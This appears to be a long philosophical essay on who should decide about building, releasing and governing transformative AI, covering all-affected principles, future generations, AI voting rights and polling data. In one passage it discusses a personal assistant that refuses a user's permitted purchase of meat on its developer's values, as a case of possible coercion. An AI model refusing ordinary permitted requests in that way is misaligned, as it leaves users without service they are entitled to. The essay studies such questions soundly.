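He thinks the debate about outsiders distracts from a problem inside the companies. Employees who argue for ethical AI depend on their employer for an income, and managers who care more about profit can ignore or dismiss them. He therefore recommends workplace democracy, which gives workers more power over their company, for instance by letting them elect representatives to a works council or own the firm. He acknowledges that workers with a larger share of the profits might care even more about profit, and that their unanimous support could make bad practices look more legitimate. So he also wants democratic states to control technology companies from outside.

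This arrangement is sensible for a homework tutor but much less convincing for a system that could endanger everyone. The staff may share a culture and obey the same managers, but that doesn't entitle them to accept the risk on outsiders' behalf, just as a family can't vote to store explosives beside its neighbors. Counting how many of the four grounds someone meets is reasonable only while the effects on outsiders are modest, because the first ground may outweigh the other three when outsiders' lives are at stake.

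Outsiders would also meet more of Chan's conditions if a company's system came to govern them. They would have to obey it, and leaving would be harder for them than for an employee who can resign.

Workplace democracy could even increase the danger. If most of a company's staff favored handing control to superintelligent systems, as some Anthropic employees reportedly do in many cases, it would give them more power to act on that view. It could still make the company safer by protecting employees who warn of dangers, but it would not give those employees any authority over people outside the company.

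Chan's proposal would therefore rely mainly on state control. Chan says the boundary problem does not specifically threaten this part of his proposal, because who should belong to a democratic society is a much broader question than how to govern AI. But if only one state can control a company that builds a dangerous system, his proposal gives no say to people in other countries whom the system could harm, which is also true of leaving the decision to any national electorate.

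### Experts, users and rival systems

Chan mainly asks who should have power inside a company. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether experts in ethics or the people affected by an AI system's behavior should choose the values it follows. Reasonable people disagree about values, and even about whether there are correct ones, so no one can justify a choice of values by proving them right. Defenders of a democratic choice hope that a fair procedure can justify it instead.

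Some argue that large groups judge well, citing Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. When each voter has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority in a group of 3 is right about 65 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of 101 about 98 percent of the time. But when each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

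Steingrüber and Baum doubt that this settles the matter. Voters rarely judge independently, and the same theorem could also support using a large panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that led people to propose a vote.

A different argument is that companies coerce people by imposing values on them through AI. In one of Steingrüber and Baum's examples, a personal assistant refuses to buy meat because of the values its developer gave it. This argument supports a democratic choice of values only if the refusal can be coercive, the coercion would be unjustified, a democratic procedure would justify it, and experts could not prevent or justify it in some other way. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four claims.

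The refusal isn't coercive, for example, if the user can easily buy the meat herself or switch to another assistant. She is then no less free than someone whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. The democratic procedure also needs rules that somebody has to justify. This resembles the regress about who votes, and Arrhenius's answer helps here too, since people can defend the rules by argument instead of holding another vote. But some people may reasonably reject the argument. The values everyone can accept may also be too few to guide a system.

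Experts might use a rule for acting under moral uncertainty that weights each moral view by how likely it is to be correct. Suppose they think there is a 10 percent chance that buying meat is seriously wrong, scored as −20, and a 90 percent chance that it is harmless and slightly useful, scored as +1. The weighted total is −1.1, so the assistant should refuse to buy it. If they lower the first probability to 4 percent, the total rises to +0.16 and the assistant should buy the meat. Whoever sets the probabilities therefore has great influence over the result, as does whoever estimates catastrophic risk in weighted voting.

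Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public input, at least in some settings, and ensuring that people can choose between AI systems with meaningfully different values. This would work well for shopping assistants, but it protects users more than other people. If a terrorist uses an AI system to design a pathogen, the victims gain nothing from having chosen a different system. A wide choice of systems may even help the terrorist find a permissive one. If a single superintelligence controlled the economy, nobody could switch to a rival, so the coercion argument for giving everyone a say would be much stronger.

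### Three values applied to the four decisions

One can apply Valentini's method to transformative AI by asking what three of the values behind democracy recommend. Equality requires that nobody's life or judgment count for less because of where they live. Security favors the decision-makers who are most likely to avoid a disaster. Freedom from domination requires that people have some check on those with power over them, though this check can be weaker than an equal vote. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, for example, considers how the public could contest companies' decisions about developing and using AI, as a check on error and exclusion.

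| Decision | Equality | Security | Freedom from domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a transformative system | An equal vote for everyone alive | Independent experts with power to block the work | A way for outsiders to get the work stopped |
| Release it | An equal vote for everyone it could seriously harm or help | Independent testing, strictest for open-weight models | A way for people abroad to block a release that nobody could undo |
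| Set its values and rules | Local choice, with a worldwide choice where one system reaches everyone | Expert limits on dangerous uses | Rival systems and a right of appeal |
| Give it governing authority | An equal vote for everyone it would rule | Whoever would govern more safely | No grant of power that people cannot take back |

The three values conflict most over the decision to build. A world vote would treat everyone equally, but billions of voters might judge the risk less well than a few independent testers. A fast decision could also improve security if a more reckless developer were close behind. As a compromise, a national government could license the work only if independent experts approved it and representatives of other countries did not veto it. This would give foreigners a means of protection, but not the equal vote that the all-affected principle is usually read as giving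 them. The all-subjected principle would normally give them neither.

The method distinguishes releases of closed models from releases of open-weight ones. The all-affected principle draws much the same distinction, based on whom a model might reach. Freedom from domination adds another reason for it, because people cannot effectively contest a release once it is irreversible. Outsiders therefore need their check on an open-weight model before its release.

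On values and rules, the method supports something close to Steingrüber and Baum's mixture for ordinary products. It gives users a claim sooner than the all-subjected principle does, because a company can have great power over people who depend on its system even if the system never gives them an order.

If an AI system were to govern the whole world, equality, like both principles, would include everyone in the electorate. But freedom from domination and self-government would count against a permanent handover even if everyone alive had voted for it. Valentini's street scheme example also suggests that giving people a vote is not always enough to bind them to the result. Security might still favor a handover if people were otherwise likely to destroy themselves.

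Valentini's method does not rank these values in advance, so someone has to judge how serious the danger is and how much freedom is worth giving up to avoid it. A company could judge that the danger was extreme, that it was the most careful developer, and that it should therefore decide alone. The all-affected principle may be too rigid for hiring committees and marriages, but it would at least require the company to explain why it had left everyone else out of the decision.

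## Whether future people and AI systems can have a say

A company that has to justify itself to everyone its decision affects needs to know whether "everyone" includes people who are not born yet. A vote on transformative AI could determine who exists at all, whereas an electoral roll normally lists people who will exist however the vote goes. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be born afterwards. If it makes the world much richer, far more people may live than otherwise would, and some of them may be AI systems. The all-affected principle already implies a worldwide electorate for this decision, and most of that electorate may not exist yet.

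### How policies change who is born

In *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö starts from an argument against the principle that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. According to the argument, the principle is impossible to follow because political decisions affect future people, who cannot be included in them today.

Tännsjö rejects including only the affected people who are available, because if the people with the most at stake are missing, giving votes to the others may only bias the result. He thinks it might then be better to include nobody. That seems hasty, since a ship's passengers still have a claim to be consulted about the route even if nobody can reach the people waiting at the next port.

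Tännsjö's own solution is to deny that political decisions affect distant generations. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A large policy changes which jobs people take, whom they meet and when they have children. The philosopher Derek Parfit found it plausible that three centuries after a community chose such a policy, none of its members would have been born if it had chosen differently. Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem.

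Tännsjö divides future people into three groups relative to a given decision. Necessary people will exist whatever the decision is. Actual people will exist, but only because of the decision that was made. Merely possible people would have existed if the decision had been different.

Suppose a government allows a company to build a transformative system in 2027. A couple's daughter, already conceived when the government decides, is a necessary person, and the decision can leave her better or worse off. Ada, born in 2250 to parents who met in a city that the AI boom created, is an actual person. She would not have existed without the decision, so Tännsjö denies that it affects her in the ordinary sense of the word. Ben, who would have been born in 2250 if the government had refused, is merely possible. He never exists, so nothing happens to him. Tännsjö thinks there are hardly any necessary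 people in the distant future, except perhaps in places so isolated that the decision makes no difference to them. On his view, the demos does not need to extend much beyond the living and their near descendants.

Tännsjö accepts what this implies about nuclear waste. If we dispose of it carelessly, people centuries from now may live worse lives than other people would have lived in their place. He thinks careless disposal would be wrong, but that anyone alive then whose life is worth living should be glad of our decision, because without it she would never have been born.

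Transformative AI might make this argument apply sooner, by changing lives so quickly that different children would be born within a few years. It might also weaken it. If AI lengthened lives to an average of 1,400 years, as Bostrom's simplest model assumes, many of the people alive in 2300 would be people alive today. They would be necessary people with ordinary stakes in the distant future.

Ada's case also depends on what it means to harm someone. Tännsjö mentions a different definition, under which we harm a person if we cause her to exist below a certain level of well-being. If Ada spends her life under an AI tyranny, she could complain about the decision even though she owes her existence to it. Tännsjö thinks this changes the meaning of "harm", but many people would probably accept the change rather than conclude that nobody had harmed Ada.

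### Survival or extinction

The argument becomes harder to accept when one option is that no more people are born. Tännsjö considers three possible futures: one with no people, one with a few extremely happy people, and one with many moderately happy people. He argues that whichever we choose, no future person will have grounds to protest on her own behalf, because the first future has no people and everyone in the other two is glad to be alive.

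Tännsjö then adds a fourth future, in which people's lives are so miserable that they would be better off without any experiences. These people would ask why we had done this to them. He still doubts that we would have affected them, since the alternative was never to exist, which is not a better condition for them to be in. This is the least convincing part of his argument. If a company knowingly created a billion minds that suffered constantly, it would be strange to say that it had done nothing to any of them.

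Extinction through an AI catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, so the living would have strong reasons of their own to vote against it. But suppose humanity ends peacefully, because AI systems care for everyone so well that people stop having children, and the last person dies content in 2150. If the living all voted for this, Tännsjö's view implies that they would have excluded nobody with a claim to take part.

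He can still say they chose badly. As a total utilitarian, he ranks outcomes by their total well-being, so he can hold that an act is very wrong even if it wrongs nobody in particular. When a decision concerns the distant future, he wants voters to look for the morally right answer instead of promoting their own interests. Like some defenders of a democratic choice of AI values, he relies on Condorcet's jury theorem.

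This separates who should vote from what they should vote for, much as Valentini does. But it leaves the unborn dependent on voters who are willing to vote against their own interests. The theorem also works against a group whose members are usually wrong, and voters are more likely to be wrong about a choice that benefits them at the expense of the unborn.

### A vote for every possible person

Arrhenius tries including future people instead, in a chapter of Bowman's collection. He imagines that every possible future person has a guardian angel, who votes for whichever option is best for that person. He is describing an ideal, and he does not suggest that anyone could set up such a system. He then asks what would happen if the living and the guardians voted in proportion to their stakes. His result depends on six assumptions:

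1. Each living person who is able to vote has a vote whose weight is proportional to her stake.
2. A guardian votes for each future person, and for each living person who is unable to vote, with a weight proportional to that person's stake.
3. A person's stake is the size of the difference between her welfare under one option and her welfare under the other, on a scale that allows comparisons between people and has a meaningful zero.
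4. If a person exists under only one option, her stake is her welfare under that option.
5. People who vote for themselves choose the option that is best for them. The result also holds if some of them vote for the greatest total good instead.
6. Voters compare options two at a time, and the option with more weighted votes wins.

These assumptions imply that the vote ranks options by total welfare. Brighouse and Fleurbaey already proved this for a fixed group of people, and their proof carries over if a person's welfare counts as zero under an option in which she does not exist. The votes for option A minus the votes for option B then equal the total welfare under A minus the total welfare under B, so A wins exactly when its total is higher.

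The new element is the fourth assumption, which implies that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing.

Suppose that eight billion living people would each lose 10 units of welfare if a company built a transformative system, and that a trillion people with a welfare of 1 would exist only if it did. The living cast 80 billion votes against building, and the guardians cast 1,000 billion in favor. Building also produces more total welfare. If each living person has 50 units without the system and 40 with it, the total is 400 billion units without it and 1,320 billion with it. The difference of 920 billion equals the guardians' margin of victory.

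| People who exist only if AI is built | Welfare of each | Votes for building | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 billion | 80 billion | Build |
| 80 billion | 1 | 80 billion | 80 billion | Tie |
| 1 trillion | 0.05 | 50 billion | 80 billion | Do not build |
| 1 trillion | −1 | 0 | 1,080 billion | Do not build |

The last row shows how much the result depends on where the scale's zero is, the point at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. If officials placed zero two units higher, a life they had scored at 1 would score −1, and the same trillion guardians would switch sides. The stakes of the living would not change, because they depend only on differences between scores. Philosophers disagree about where zero is, and a vote could not settle the question, because the weight of each vote would depend on the answer.

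The guardians would not always favor building. Suppose a quick launch would benefit each of the eight billion living people by 10 units but add 10 percentage points to the risk of an extinction that would prevent the trillion lives. If each guardian's weight is multiplied by that added probability, the guardians cast 100 billion votes against the launch, and the living cast 80 billion for it. Advocates of speed and advocates of caution could therefore both claim the support of the unborn, depending on how they estimated the risks.

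The theorem also leads to Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Tännsjö discusses a choice between ten billion very happy people and eleven billion whose lives are barely worth living. If each guardian had one vote, the larger group would win. With weighted votes, if the first group has a welfare of 100 each and the second a welfare of 1, the ten billion win by 1,000 billion votes to 11 billion. But the second group would win if it had more than a trillion members. Tännsjö accepts the Repugnant Conclusion as a moral view, yet he thinks this way of representing people stretches the imagination too far. Arrhenius observes that one could treat the theorem either as a refutation of this kind of representation or as a new, partly democratic reason to accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

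### If existence benefits nobody

The fourth assumption can be challenged because a person who never exists has no level of welfare, not even zero, so perhaps we can't say that existing is better for her than never existing. If existence can be neither better nor worse for anyone, the trillion people have nothing at stake, their guardians have no reason to prefer either option, and the living win by 80 billion votes to none. Arrhenius concludes that on this view present people would probably rule the world, since most future people exist under some options and not under others.

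That conclusion, which may look like common sense, also applies to minds that would suffer. Suppose the system would benefit each living person by 10 units and create a trillion miserable minds. These minds would have no stake either, and the living would approve the plan unanimously.

One could count the harm of a miserable life but not the benefit of a good one. Guardians could then vote to prevent terrible lives, but not to bring happy people into existence. Many people would find this attractive, since we usually think we have a duty not to create a child who will only suffer, but no duty to create a happy one. But then nobody would vote on behalf of the trillion happy people whom extinction would prevent. Their absence could still count as a loss to the world, for example on Tännsjö's view, but not as a reason to give them a say.

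### Crowding out the living

If existence can benefit people, the living have only about 7 percent of the votes in the first example, and they lose even if they all agree. The trillion could also be AI minds who replace us. If each of the eight billion people they replaced would lose 50 units, the living would have 400 billion votes and would still lose to the AI minds' 1,000 billion. A procedure that began as a way to protect people from decisions made without them would then have approved their deaths over their unanimous objection.

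The philosopher Lars Bergström raised this worry about crowding out in 2005, and Arrhenius grants that the result may look like the opposite of democracy. As in his answer to Nozick's suitors example, he allows for other kinds of say, such as a veto, or only a right to join the discussion or make proposals. He leaves open which of these would suit future people in decisions about existence.

If the woman in Nozick's example has a veto over her marriage, living people have at least as strong a claim to veto a plan that would kill them for the sake of people who may never exist. A veto would protect them from the trillion guardians, and the guardians could still argue that the living were being shortsighted.

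Guardians could also have their own veto over decisions that would leave future people permanently worse off. But two vetoes can produce deadlock, and the outcome then depends on what happens by default. Deadlock harms people who are dying now if the default is that nobody builds a transformative system, and the vetoes protect nobody if the default is that companies carry on.

In his 2020 dissertation *Who Should Decide?*, Andreas Bengtson discusses a milder check, which he adapts from Ekeli's proposal for future people. A third of a legislature could delay a bill or demand a referendum on it. Nobody would vote on behalf of trillions, and the living would still make the final decision, but they would have to make it slowly and in public. For a decision about AI, a delay might be most of what future people need, because it would give the living time to notice that they are about to do something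 irreversible.

### Representatives nobody can dismiss

Even a guardian with only a right to speak is a surrogate representative, someone who speaks or votes for those who cannot choose or dismiss their representative. Parents do this for small children, but the children may one day tell them what they got wrong. Tännsjö rejects proposals to reserve seats in an assembly for representatives of the future, arguing that their constituents could never hold them responsible.

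Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, distinguishes two ways such representation can fail. Misrepresentation means making mistaken or self-serving claims about what future people need. Negligence means giving their interests too little weight, even when everyone understands them. Unlike living people, unborn people cannot object when a politician misdescribes their wishes. Setälä still expects public discussion to correct some misrepresentation, because living people can challenge one another's claims. She is less hopeful about negligence, because unborn people have no names or faces to arouse sympathy and protecting them may require sacrifices that voters do not want to make.

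AI makes both failures easy. An executive who wants to build quickly can claim to speak for the trillions of future people who will enjoy the results, and a campaigner who wants to stop can claim to speak for the trillions who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Neither will ever hear from the people they speak for. If the executive owns shares in the company, she also has a financial motive to believe what she says on their behalf.

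The problem is less severe for generations that will reach voting age in our lifetimes. Sjöstedt (2023), in *Should Democracy Become Intergenerational?*, argues that we can represent them because they can authorize their representatives retroactively. More distant generations cannot do this, and Sjöstedt compares them to another country, whose right to govern itself we must not undermine. He thinks of generations as sharing democracy by taking turns, as two people might share a car by using it on different days instead of each taking half the parts.

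Retroactive authorization by future people seems more like approval of the result, since the decision-makers had no right to act for them at the time. AI could also make such approval less meaningful. If an AI system teaches children, supplies their news and advises them on how to vote, they may approve of the decision to build it partly because it has shaped their opinions.

Taking turns is a more useful idea. It explains what is wrong with giving an AI system permanent authority, since every later generation would lose its turn. It also doesn't require us to guess what people in 2250 will want, because they could decide for themselves. But it doesn't explain what would be bad about extinction, because there would be no later generations to lose their turn.

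### Rules that outlast their makers

The all-subjected principle avoids some of these difficulties, because a person can be subject to a rule without being worse off because of it. Ada must obey whatever rules an AI government enforces in 2250, so she is subject to them even though she would not otherwise have existed.

Bengtson argues that present decisions can subject future people in this way. In one of his examples, a country decides that everyone born after January 1, 2025 must spend a year in the military when they turn 19. The army already has enough soldiers, but voters think that discipline will be good for the young. None of those people had been born when Bengtson wrote this, and the voters did not need to know who they would be. He makes the same point about a constitution that takes options away from later generations because its makers do not trust them to choose well. Under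 the all-subjected principle, these people should have had a say.

Their claim is weaker if they can repeal the rule. Voters could abolish conscription before the first of those children turned 19, whereas a constitution is harder to change. AI could make some rules even harder to change. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest that people might build AI systems to enforce treaties, constitutions or laws permanently. Exact copies of a mind committed to a rule would stay committed to it, unlike many successors of human founders. Such systems could permanently protect either minority rights or a tyranny. Bostrom and Shulman recommend limiting permanent choices early on, particularly those that could remove people's will to reverse them.

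Bengtson himself rejects both the all-subjected and the all-affected principles. Besides the objection he made with Lippert-Rasmussen, he argues that a person may control less of her own life when she joins an electorate, because she gives up a large share of control over herself for a tiny share of control over many other people. He prefers the view that democracy is valuable because it is part of living together as equals. To live together as equals in the relevant sense, people must be able to talk and adjust their conduct to each other. We can do neither with people in 2250, so Bengtson concludes that they should have no say, even in climate policy.

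Bengtson is probably right that we can't live as equals with people we will never meet, but we could still rule them. A government that made rules that could never be changed, for people who could never reply, would have more complete power over them than most tyrants have had over their subjects. Bengtson can answer that this would be unjust but not undemocratic, though the difference would hardly matter to Ada. Either way, the living would have no authority to bind her permanently, and appointing a guardian to vote for her would not give them that authority.

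By Bengtson's test, a chatbot that talks with people and adjusts to what they say may come closer to membership than Ada does.

### What an AI system would need

In another chapter of Bowman's collection, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg ask when an AI system could belong to the demos. They do not think that members must in principle be human, since associations can already be members of larger democratic associations. They argue that an AI system would have to meet three conditions.

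The first condition is that the decision affects the system's interests or that the system is subject to the decision, depending on which principle one accepts. This condition is easy to meet. A system that pursues goals has interests in a loose sense, and a law that restricts its use affects those interests. A legislature could also make the system a legal person, as legislatures and courts have done with rivers in New Zealand and India.

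A virus has interests in the same loose sense, so Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg add a second condition, moral standing, which means that the system's interests must matter for its own sake. They think the best test of moral standing is whether the system is conscious. A stricter test would ask whether it can form and pursue plans for its own life, but that would imply that the interests of small children and some people with intellectual disabilities do not matter politically.

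The third condition is agency, meaning the system must be able to act politically. On the most demanding version, this includes judging whether a law is legitimate. Obeying a law is not enough, because an outside observer could not tell whether the system accepted the law's authority or simply adapted to it, as people adapt to the danger of heights.

An AI system could have moral standing without agency, or the reverse. If it could suffer but not understand politics, it would be like an animal, which needs protection rather than a vote. A system that argued well about politics but experienced nothing would have no interest of its own in being free. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg doubt that AI systems will necessarily ever meet all the conditions. AI systems now seem closer to agency than to moral standing. Bostrom and Shulman noted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already surpassed every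 nonhuman animal at moral argument. Its successors are far more capable, but their fluency in argument does not show that they feel anything.

Experts may not be able to settle whether AI systems are conscious. John Horgan (2026), in *Should Killer Robots Have Rights?*, quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that some leading theories of consciousness imply that we are about to create conscious AI, while others imply that nothing like today's systems could be conscious. Horgan finds the debate irritating and thinks it distracts philosophers from real problems. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, predicts that the disagreement will be deep and hard to resolve, partly because some people will become attached to AI systems and others will find the idea of conscious AI absurd. It recommends continuing public deliberation. That is sensible,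 but it raises the boundary problem again, because humans would be deliberating about whether to admit AI systems, and the systems would have no vote unless humans had already admitted them.

Others want to give AI systems some standing without first settling whether they are conscious. Farzulla (2026), in *Stakes Without Voice*, bases political standing on what a system does and how it works, including whether it is autonomous, keeps learning and has a vulnerable existence. Su and Teo, in *Can AI Agents have Rights?*, also separate rights from consciousness. They suggest that rights for AI agents could counterbalance companies' power over them, and they answer the objection that such rights would dilute human rights. These arguments might justify limits on what companies may do to their AI systems, but they are weaker as arguments for giving those systems votes. If a system cannot benefit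 from being free, it is hard to see whom its vote would protect, and a company that controlled an AI system with a vote would become more powerful.

The case for inclusion is much stronger for a system that resembles a person. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI system closely modeled on a human brain, whose makers train her to be safe and useful. She lives under laws and social rules but may not vote, own property or make contracts. Her company also stops her from developing political opinions because they might annoy customers. The paper argues that this plausibly wrongs her, because a rational being with her abilities has a significant interest in having a say in arrangements that affect her.

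Emma satisfies all three conditions, but the company that trains her shapes her values, watches her constantly and deceives her about whether she is being tested. The paper argues that her consent to this treatment would mean little, because the company would have engineered it. The same reasoning applies to her vote. Parents and schools shape human voters too, but they rarely choose a child's opinions in detail or test thousands of versions of the child until one has the opinions they want. Emma may therefore have a strong claim to a vote while her company has no right to the influence her vote would give it.

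### When companies can copy voters

Companies could also make as many Emmas as they could afford to run. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. If each of the 100 million geniuses in Amodei's imagined data center had a vote, the center's owner could control more votes than there are voters in most countries.

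One way to change the rule is to divide votes instead of multiplying them. If Emma made a copy of herself, each would have half a vote, so copying would gain her nothing. This works at first, while the two are nearly identical. But after twenty years of separate lives, they would be different people with different interests, each still with only half a vote. Giving every copy a full vote after a waiting period would be fairer to the copies, but a company could still gain votes by making copies early enough for the waiting period to end before a vote. It could also avoid a rule about copies by training new minds that were not exact copies of any existing one.

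Bostrom and Shulman lean toward regulating the creation of new minds. They propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience should have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. But they allow the law to treat them differently for practical reasons. For instance, if someone mass-produced minds illegally, the law might limit the copies' political power to remove the incentive to make them.

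This would protect elections by penalizing minds that had done nothing wrong. If a country limited families to two children, few people would think it fair to deny a third child the vote because her parents had broken the law. But unlike children, these minds could be copied 100 million times before an election. Strictly controlling who may create them, and how many, would therefore be better than punishing the copies afterwards. The controls would also have to apply worldwide, or companies would create the copies wherever the rules were weakest.

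Giving everyone a say in proportion to their stakes would make the problem worse. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider minds that would have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence because they could benefit far more than any human. Suppose a company made a million minds, each with 10,000 times as much at stake as an average person. Under this rule, their votes would have the weight of 10 billion people's, enough to outvote everyone alive.

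It is easier to share resources than to share control. In their 2023 paper, Bostrom and Shulman compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds, and giving digital minds 99.99 percent and humans the rest. If AI created enormous wealth, even 0.01 percent might make humans nearly as well off as having all of it, so the third option would satisfy both sides almost completely. No similar bargain works for votes, since a group with 0.01 percent of them has no control. Humans would also need some assurance that the majority would not later take away the humans' share of resources.

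*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”*, an online reply, objects that Bostrom and Shulman are too conservative and adapt human rights to beings they may not fit. Voting seems a good example, since it assumes that we can count voters, that each has one life, and that nobody created them to win the vote. *AI and Political Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, describes rights for AI systems as a contested possibility and discusses which basic assumptions of political theory may need rethinking.

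These difficulties make it risky to give AI systems votes before societies can control copying. Wrongly denying Emma the vote would be a serious injustice, which humans could later end but not undo. But if they wrongly grant it, the new voters may be numerous enough to block any attempt to take it back. This is a reason to postpone the vote while protecting AI systems that may be conscious and letting someone independent of their makers speak for them. It is also a reason not to create beings like Emma until societies know how to include them, because a company that creates someone with a claim to a vote forces everyone else either to wrong her or to share power with whoever designed her.

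## Whether a different electorate would decide differently

If every plausible electorate would make the same decision about transformative AI, it would matter less in practice which one was entitled to make it. Pollsters can't survey people who haven't been born yet, but they have surveyed people in dozens of countries, and the results allow a rough comparison between an American electorate and a much larger one.

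### Americans on pace and superintelligence

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, surveyed 2,140 US adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Sixty-four percent said that AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Twenty-seven percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

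These questions concern speed, and people who want AI to slow down may still want superintelligence built eventually. A poll for the Future of Life Institute, which organized a public call to prohibit superintelligence, dealt more directly with whether to build it. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025 (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The poll defined "superhuman AI" for respondents as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent said nobody should ever develop it, and another 34 percent said developers should first confirm that they could control it and make it safe. Only 16 percent wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as quickly as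 possible.

Even within this one country, the result of a vote would depend on which options were on the ballot. A permanent ban would probably lose to a ban that lasted until the technology was safe. But if the only alternative to a permanent ban were to continue as now, many of the 34 percent might vote for the ban.

The respondents did not insist that Americans should decide, either. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that when pollsters asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, international scientific organizations came first, national government agencies a close second, and the companies developing the technology fourth.

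### One question, three electorates

No comparable worldwide poll on superintelligence is available, so we have to compare electorates on a more general question. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center study of 25 countries. Pew asked people whether the "increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. It surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June.

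A simple average of the national results gives each country the same influence, much as the UN General Assembly does. Weighting the results by population comes closer to a world vote. The weights below are approximate national populations in 2025. They include children, so countries with young populations, such as Nigeria, have somewhat more influence than they would in an electorate of adults.

| Electorate | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | No answer |
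|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 50% | 38% | 10% | 1% |
| Average of 25 countries | 35% | 43% | 16% | 6% |
| 25 countries, weighted by population | 29% | 41% | 15% | 14% |
| The same, without India | 36% | 43% | 14% | 6% |

Half of Americans are mainly concerned, but in the larger electorates the biggest group has mixed feelings. Concerned people still outnumber excited people in every row, by five to one in the United States and about two to one in the population-weighted result.

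Suppose a ballot offered only concern and excitement, and people who gave Pew no answer did not vote. In the United States, excitement would lose by 50 to 48 even if everyone with mixed feelings chose it. Across the 25 countries, weighted by population, excitement would win if slightly more than two-thirds of people with mixed feelings chose it. The larger electorate could therefore reverse the American result.

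India has about 41 percent of the weight in this imaginary electorate. But 26 percent of Indians gave no answer to the question, and only 46 percent had heard even a little about AI, so the largest bloc is also among the least informed about AI.

The 25 countries contain about 3.6 billion people, or 43 percent of humanity. Five of the ten most populous countries are missing: China, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Russia and Ethiopia. Adding China, the most important of these, would put excitement ahead of concern in the weighted result only if excited people there outnumbered concerned people by more than 36 percentage points. The largest such lead in any country Pew surveyed was 8 points, in Israel. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* reached more of the world, covering 21 countries with 63 percent of its population. Those countries must have included China, because no 21 countries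 could reach that share without it.

### A question on which the majority changes

Pew also asked how much people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. That question is more relevant to the case for a national electorate, because Americans now have far more influence over the leading companies than anyone else does.

| Electorate | A lot of trust or some | Not much trust or none |
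|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 44% | 47% |
| Average of 25 countries | 42% | 45% |
| 25 countries, weighted by population | 52% | 32% |
| The same, without India | 44% | 42% |

Americans narrowly distrust the United States on this question, and so does the public in the average country. If each person counts equally, rather than each country, a majority trusts the United States. Most of the change comes from India, where 64 percent trust it, but Nigeria (79 percent) and Indonesia (54 percent) also contribute. In France, 21 percent trust it.

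A world electorate might therefore be friendlier to American leadership than Americans or Europeans expect. But this result is more fragile than the one about concern. If China were included and distrust there exceeded trust by about 53 points, only slightly more than in France, overall trust and distrust would tie. Pew also asked the question early in 2025, and what American companies and officials have done since could have changed people's answers. And people who trust the United States to regulate AI may still not want it to decide on their behalf. Far more Indians trust their own country to regulate AI (89 percent) than trust the United States to do so.

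### Hope outside the West

Gallup's more recent results suggest that worldwide opinion is much more positive. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, although worry was high in Western ones. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) explains that Gallup named the pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West" because people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future.

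Wording probably explains part of the contrast, though opinion may also have changed since Pew's survey, and the two organizations questioned different countries. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain before Gallup's 2026 World Poll. Interviewers asked whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried, and many refused to choose. An Indian woman said she was 70 percent hopeful and 30 percent worried. A South African who called ChatGPT his company's fifteenth employee was proud of it, but also feared that "this thing is gonna kill us". Gallup replaced the choice with a separate yes-or-no question about each feeling, so a respondent can now count as both happy and worried.

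The interviewees also generally took "AI" to mean chatbots. Knowing that someone likes a chatbot tells us very little about whether they think a company should build superintelligence.

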